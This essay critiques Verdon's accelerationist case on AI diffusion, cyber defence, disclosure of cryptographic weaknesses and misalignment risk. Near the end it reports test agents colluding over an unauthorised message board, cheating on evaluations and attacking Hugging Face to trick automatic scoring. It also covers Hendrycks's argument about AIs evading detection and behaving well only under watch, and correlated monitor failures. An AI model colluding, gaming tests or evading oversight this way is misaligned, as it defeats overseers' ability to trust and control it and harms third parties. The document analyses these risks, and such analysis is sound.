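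In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues for opening frontier models to as wide a range of defenders as possible, including security staff at thousands of organisations, open-source enthusiasts, graduate students and attendees of the hacker convention DEF CON. Saxe wants this many people involved because somebody has to turn a model into a system that reliably finds and repairs flaws, which Saxe thinks will take an enormous amount of innovation. A small hospital is also unlikely to be on any lab's list of trusted customers.

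Nvidia has assembled an alliance of more than 35 companies that promotes open-source AI as a tool for cyber defence, according to StationLM. Nvidia also sells the chips people use to run open-source models.

Finding flaws is only part of a defender's job. Security teams have long used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever said that fuzzing at scale soon produces "mountains and mountains of crashes", and that the real work is determining which of them are vulnerabilities. Software engineers also have to spend time connecting a project to the testing system. AI can help with these tasks too, but a volunteer who maintains a program alone may still struggle to handle a thousand new reports.

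After a software flaw is fixed, people still have to install the fix. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting the flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and kept secret. In May criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. The fix had been available for two months by then, but many defenders hadn't installed it.

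Both sides of the argument about diffusion can cite WannaCry. Verdon could point out that a powerful agency hoarded a dangerous capability and then lost control of it, as he fears a leading AI lab might. But the attack came within weeks of the tool's public release, and equal access didn't help the hospitals because they already had access to everything they needed to protect themselves.

AI may make delays in installing security fixes more dangerous. Skilled attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, then target anyone who hasn't updated. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists faster exploitation of new vulnerabilities among the ways better models help attackers. The post objects to treating security as a contest in which "the good model" beats "the bad model". Better models help both defenders and attackers, but an organisation that is slow to update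 faces the stronger attacks without benefiting from the improved defences.

For software, the strongest case is for giving defenders access in stages. The people who maintain widely used programs should get it first, because each of their fixes protects millions of users. Everyone else should follow fairly soon, since small organisations also need the tools and attackers will get something similar within months. This approach would spread AI much more widely than permanently restricting access, but less quickly than releasing it to everyone at once.

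### Cryptography

On 5 December 2026 the two leading American labs took an even more cautious approach. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers.

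This is an example of better AI helping defence. The replacement encryption already exists, and people now have a strong reason to adopt it before criminals learn how to exploit the weaknesses. But it helped because the finders kept the discovery to themselves. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, plan to complete their switch only in the first half of 2027. If everyone had received the models and methods on the day of the announcement, attackers could have started work at once, while most defenders would have needed months or years to replace their encryption.

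Verdon's worry about concentrated power applies here too. The US government protects American networks, but it also employs people to break other countries' codes. It learned of the weaknesses before almost everyone who depends on the affected algorithms, so a bank in Brazil has to trust it to use that knowledge only for defence.

The weaknesses may not stay secret for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could do the same, and open-weight models may soon be able to as well. While they remain secret, most defenders have to decide how urgently to replace their encryption without knowing which parts are weak.

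## What the argument says about misaligned AI, and how critics read it

Air filters and software fixes protect people from attacks by other people, but a misaligned system, one with aims nobody intended, might already be running on the defenders' own computers. Verdon thinks this danger is minor compared with the danger of a few people controlling all the AI. Some of his reasons are much better than others.

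### Buyers, lawsuits and dogs

Verdon relies mainly on the market to make AI reliable, backed by legal liability for harm. On his podcast, Lex Fridman read him four proposals from a 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others: independent audits of AI labs, spending a third of AI research money on safety, compulsory safety measures for models with dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon already favoured liability. He called the one-third share arbitrary because he thought companies would spend whatever it took to make their products reliable enough to sell. He also expected auditing firms to appear without a law, because customers would want proof of reliability.

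This is convincing for faults that customers notice and can sue over. If an AI bookkeeper loses invoices, its owner replaces it. It is much less convincing for disasters, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth \$1 billion can save \$20 million a year by skipping safety tests, and skipping them adds a 1% yearly chance of an accident that does \$100 billion of damage. The expected damage is \$1 billion a year, but the firm itself expects to lose at most \$10 million, so it comes out ahead by skipping the tests. A law requiring insurance might help, but Verdon wants no regulation for now.

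According to the diyhpl.us transcript of the 2023 Twitter Space, Verdon also said that rich companies had let their cultures decay because they were making so much money that there was "no selective pressure". (Selective pressure is whatever makes some variants spread and others die out.) An AI lab with billions of dollars from investors may escape the market's discipline in the same way.

He compares the shaping of AI to the breeding of dogs from wolves. He expects "highly aligned AI" because people keep running the models that are useful to them and drop the rest. Developers can also alter a model much faster than breeders can alter a dog, which strengthens his case. But breeders could see which dogs bit people, and the dogs didn't know they were being selected. A sufficiently capable AI could work out that people were deciding which models to keep, and behave well for that reason.

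### A product that only looks safe

Fisher's theorem, from the *Notes*, doesn't solve this problem. It takes a slightly different form for products that compete in rounds. Let $p_i$ be a product's share of the market and $w_i$ its fitness, the factor by which its sales multiply each round. Its share in the next round is $p_iw_i/\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the mean fitness. The change in the mean is then

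$$\sum_i\frac{p_iw_i}{\bar w}\,w_i-\bar w=\frac{\sum_i p_iw_i^2-\bar w^2}{\bar w}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(w)}{\bar w}.$$

In words, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean.

If two equally common AI products have fitness 1.0 and 1.2, the mean fitness is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. The mean then rises by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, to 1.109, and the fitter product's share grows from 50% to about 54.5%.

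The fitter product may sell better because it is safer, or it may be more dangerous but sell better because its maker spent the safety budget on making it seem trustworthy and buyers can't tell. Its fitness is 1.2 in both cases, and mean fitness still rises to 1.109. Whether the market favours safety depends on how well buyers and their auditors can detect danger, which the theorem doesn't cover.

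Selection also reduces variety. If nobody launches anything new, the fitter product has about 97% of the market after twenty rounds, and almost everyone is running the same AI. Verdon answers that new competitors keep arriving. In 2023 he could point to Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral as rivals to OpenAI.

### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) cites the same theorem but draws a much more pessimistic conclusion. He notes that natural selection occurs whenever variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. He argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own traits at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it.

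In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all of the first one's options and some extra ones, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Competition also pushes companies to check their AI less, because checking is slow and the AI is usually right. Eventually AIs help to design their successors, and the original developers' intentions matter less and less. Hendrycks lists both being useful and seeming useful among the traits that could help an AI spread.

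One of his other examples supports Verdon, though. To show that evolution happens outside biology, Hendrycks describes how Internet Explorer lost its users to browsers such as Chrome after it gained a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure. Users left an unreliable product even though Microsoft had made it hard to remove. But they could see the broken pages, and nothing terrible happened while they decided whether to switch.

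When Fridman put Hendrycks's argument to him, Verdon agreed that AI was evolving but said people were doing the selecting, as they had with dogs. He added that people and AI are very effective together, and doubted that AI alone would displace teams of people and AI.

The reply is reasonable as long as people do the selecting. Lions evolved to kill rivals' cubs because they reproduce without people choosing which ones breed, whereas a model spreads only if somebody chooses to run it. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on his further claim that competition will make people hand over that choice. He answers the point about combinations by saying that adding toddlers to a jury of adults doesn't make it more accurate. Chess gives him some support. For some years a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the programs improved until the player added very little.

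Verdon's other reassurance is that today's models have "little to no interest in self-persistence". He told Manifold that they start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down. This fits badly with his own physics-based claim that whatever is best at persisting and replicating will become more common. If that's right, AIs that try to persist should eventually crowd out those that don't. Verdon partly accepts this. He said that if machines do come to care about persisting, people who want to unplug them and bomb data centres will provoke a war.

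### Fear, and the probability of doom

That warning is part of a broader argument that fear of AI helps bring about what people fear. Verdon calls this process "hyperstition", a word for beliefs that help make themselves true. He says people steer towards whatever they keep thinking about, just as "the car goes where the eyes look". His best example is the AI industry. He says people worried about human-level AI described it so vividly that company founders saw an enormously valuable product, then hired those same people to build it.

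There is some truth in this history, and Verdon might have added that language models learn from text full of stories about rogue AI. But people who fear something often prevent it. Aircraft engineers routinely imagine crashes, and flying is very safe. Verdon also doesn't follow his own advice. When Hsu asked for his nightmare scenario, he said he almost didn't want to think about it, then described a world government that rules through AI. If dwelling on a disaster makes it more likely, he should also avoid warning about tyranny.

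He also refuses to give a probability that AI will kill most or all people, often called "p(doom)". He told Fridman that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening futures, and that nobody can add up all the possible futures of a chaotic system. He asks people who predict doom to describe each step that would lead to it and give each a probability, and says he usually finds at least one step that is physically impossible or very unlikely.

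It's fair to ask this, but the answer can mislead if people consider only one route to disaster. Suppose a route has five steps, each with a probability of one half. The whole route then has a probability of about 3%. With twenty such independent routes, the chance that at least one happens is about 47%. These numbers are invented, and real routes would overlap, but rejecting routes one at a time doesn't show that the total risk is small.

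Chaos also doesn't rule out every forecast. Nobody can predict the weather in Montreal on a given day next January, but it will probably be cold. Verdon won't put a number on the odds, but he makes this sort of forecast himself when he says that the laws of physics favour a better future, and that AI tyranny is much more likely than what he calls "Sci-Fi based priors".

Hsu suggested to Verdon that worried people might accept plenty of experimentation if they could cut off the worst outcomes for humanity. Verdon replied that they can't make that trade, because disruptive innovation also comes from the extremes. Drug trials seem to be a counterexample, since they slow down good medicines but stop many poisonous ones without ending medical progress. In the 2023 Space, Verdon had praised American states for trying different Covid policies and learning from the results, but states can learn this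 way only if a failed experiment in one leaves the others intact.

### Would Verdon mind if AI replaced people?

Some critics doubt that Verdon would count the end of humanity as a failure. The *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", where "substrate" means the material a mind runs on. The *Notes* also describe Beff as a post-humanist and say consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. In a post that Reason quotes, Verdon says e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

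Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of an AI catastrophe, and Zvi Mowshowitz both take such passages to mean that Verdon accepts or even welcomes the replacement of humans. Yudkowsky wasn't sure what he and Verdon would debate, since he thought they expected much the same outcome and Verdon approved of it. Mowshowitz stressed that most people who use the e/acc label don't agree with Verdon about this, and estimated that perhaps 15% do.

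Defenders call this reading a smear. One anonymous defender argued that e/acc is a belief in alignment by default, in which markets won't produce an AI that kills everyone because that would destroy an enormous amount of value. According to this defender, the founders think rogue AI is very unlikely, and their line about biology means that if an asteroid killed all humans, surviving machines would be better than nothing. The *Notes* do say there is "no need to worry" about "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones will outcompete them. But they offer no evidence for this, and "fitness" in Fisher's theorem has nothing to do with consciousness or safety.

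Verdon's own forecasts mostly describe humans merging and coexisting with AI. He told Fridman that in the most likely future, "humans augment themselves with AI" and live alongside other AI that has no tie to biology. He said trade will align the two groups, as it already aligns people and companies. In 2026 he told Manifold that he wanted to "engineer a symbiotic outcome" and would upload his own mind if he could. His forecast depends on humans staying useful to AI, because trade protects people only while they have something to offer.

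The three readings concern what Verdon values, what he thinks is likely and what he expects to happen, so he could hold all three views at once. Hsu asked what he would say to somebody who doesn't want humans to go away, whatever comes after them. Verdon said he understood the wish, since evolution favours it, but that people should look at every competing gene and idea impartially. He said humans who stay biological and unchanged will "progressively become low fitness and die out", and that he is "at peace" with all the possible paths. He also said he wanted to avoid unnecessary suffering and a war with the machines.

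It's fair to say that Verdon accepts the gradual replacement of people by AI, but not that he wants AI to kill them. So when he promises that spreading AI leads to a good future, he may be including futures that most of his listeners would call a disaster.

Mowshowitz also objects that e/acc combines several incompatible positions under one label, some much more reasonable than others. He considers Verdon's own position extreme but doesn't accuse him of hiding it. Verdon sounded more moderate in the 2026 interview, where he hoped for a "synthesis" with his opponents and wanted to align people and machines with each other, though he still told people to accelerate or die. Verdon calls Beff Jezos an "instrumental character", which may excuse some of the tweets, but the line about the biological substrate comes from a long statement of principles.

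### Could other AIs stop a misaligned one?

A decentraliser can still argue that one misaligned system wouldn't matter much because many others would outnumber it. This argument only works if no system gets too far ahead. In July 2026, Verdon argued with roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name, about whether one system could outgrow all the others.

The answer depends on how capability affects growth. Verdon expects exponential growth. If every system grows at the same percentage rate, one that starts twice as capable as its rival stays exactly twice as capable. But if more capable systems also improve at a higher percentage rate, the lead widens. Suppose capability $C$ follows $dC/dt=kC^2$, so that

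$$C(t)=\frac{C_0}{1-kC_0t}.$$

The leader's capability grows without bound as $t$ approaches $1/(kC_0)$. By then, a rival that started half as capable has only doubled, reaching the leader's starting level. The formula would stop holding long before capability became infinite, and Verdon rightly points to physical limits on computation. Those limits would cap the leader's capability, but they don't ensure that any rival gets close to it.

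The systems also have to fail independently. Suppose ten AIs watch for dangerous behaviour and each misses 20% of incidents. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss about one incident in ten million. If they all make the same mistakes, together they will still miss 20%, the same as one AI alone.

Events at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how badly the independence of AI agents can fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, with help from Redwood Research. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and had put them in separate environments. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and helped each other cheat on the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, most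 often to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

The roughly 500 agents that communicated without joining the attack didn't prevent it. Greenblatt also reports that some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the group. This is a problem for Verdon's point about self-persistence, because agents willing to end their own runs still took part in a harmful joint effort.

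However, nearly all the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and the agents had similar tasks. Verdon wants rival systems with different owners, so this is a weak test of his proposal. A competitor's AI would have had no stake in those scores, and its owner might have been glad to expose OpenAI's agents.

AI teams can also fail without plotting anything. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams made of copies of the same model. In one task, the AI had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below \$1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at \$4,000 each and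 discharging the rest at \$500 each, for an average of at least \$1,445 per patient.

A single agent tended to favour catching sepsis. A team with one manager and eight programmers did worse, by 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and about one with Sonnet 4.6. Better models didn't always make worse teams, however. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between the single agent and the team, at three points.

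The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and less likely to try to fix the harm they found. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix, the average gap across models fell from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker in the news task.

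Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write a safety document and give one agent the authority to fix any part of the program. This counts against the hope that adding more AIs automatically adds more scrutiny, though it doesn't refute Verdon, who told Fridman that hierarchies work well inside companies.

These teams again consisted of copies of one developer's models, this time working towards a shared goal. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test whether AIs with competing owners would catch each other's failures. Competing owners would at least have a motive to look for them. But Hendrycks expects companies with weaker designs to copy the stronger ones, and if they do, their AIs may miss the same failures even though their owners compete.
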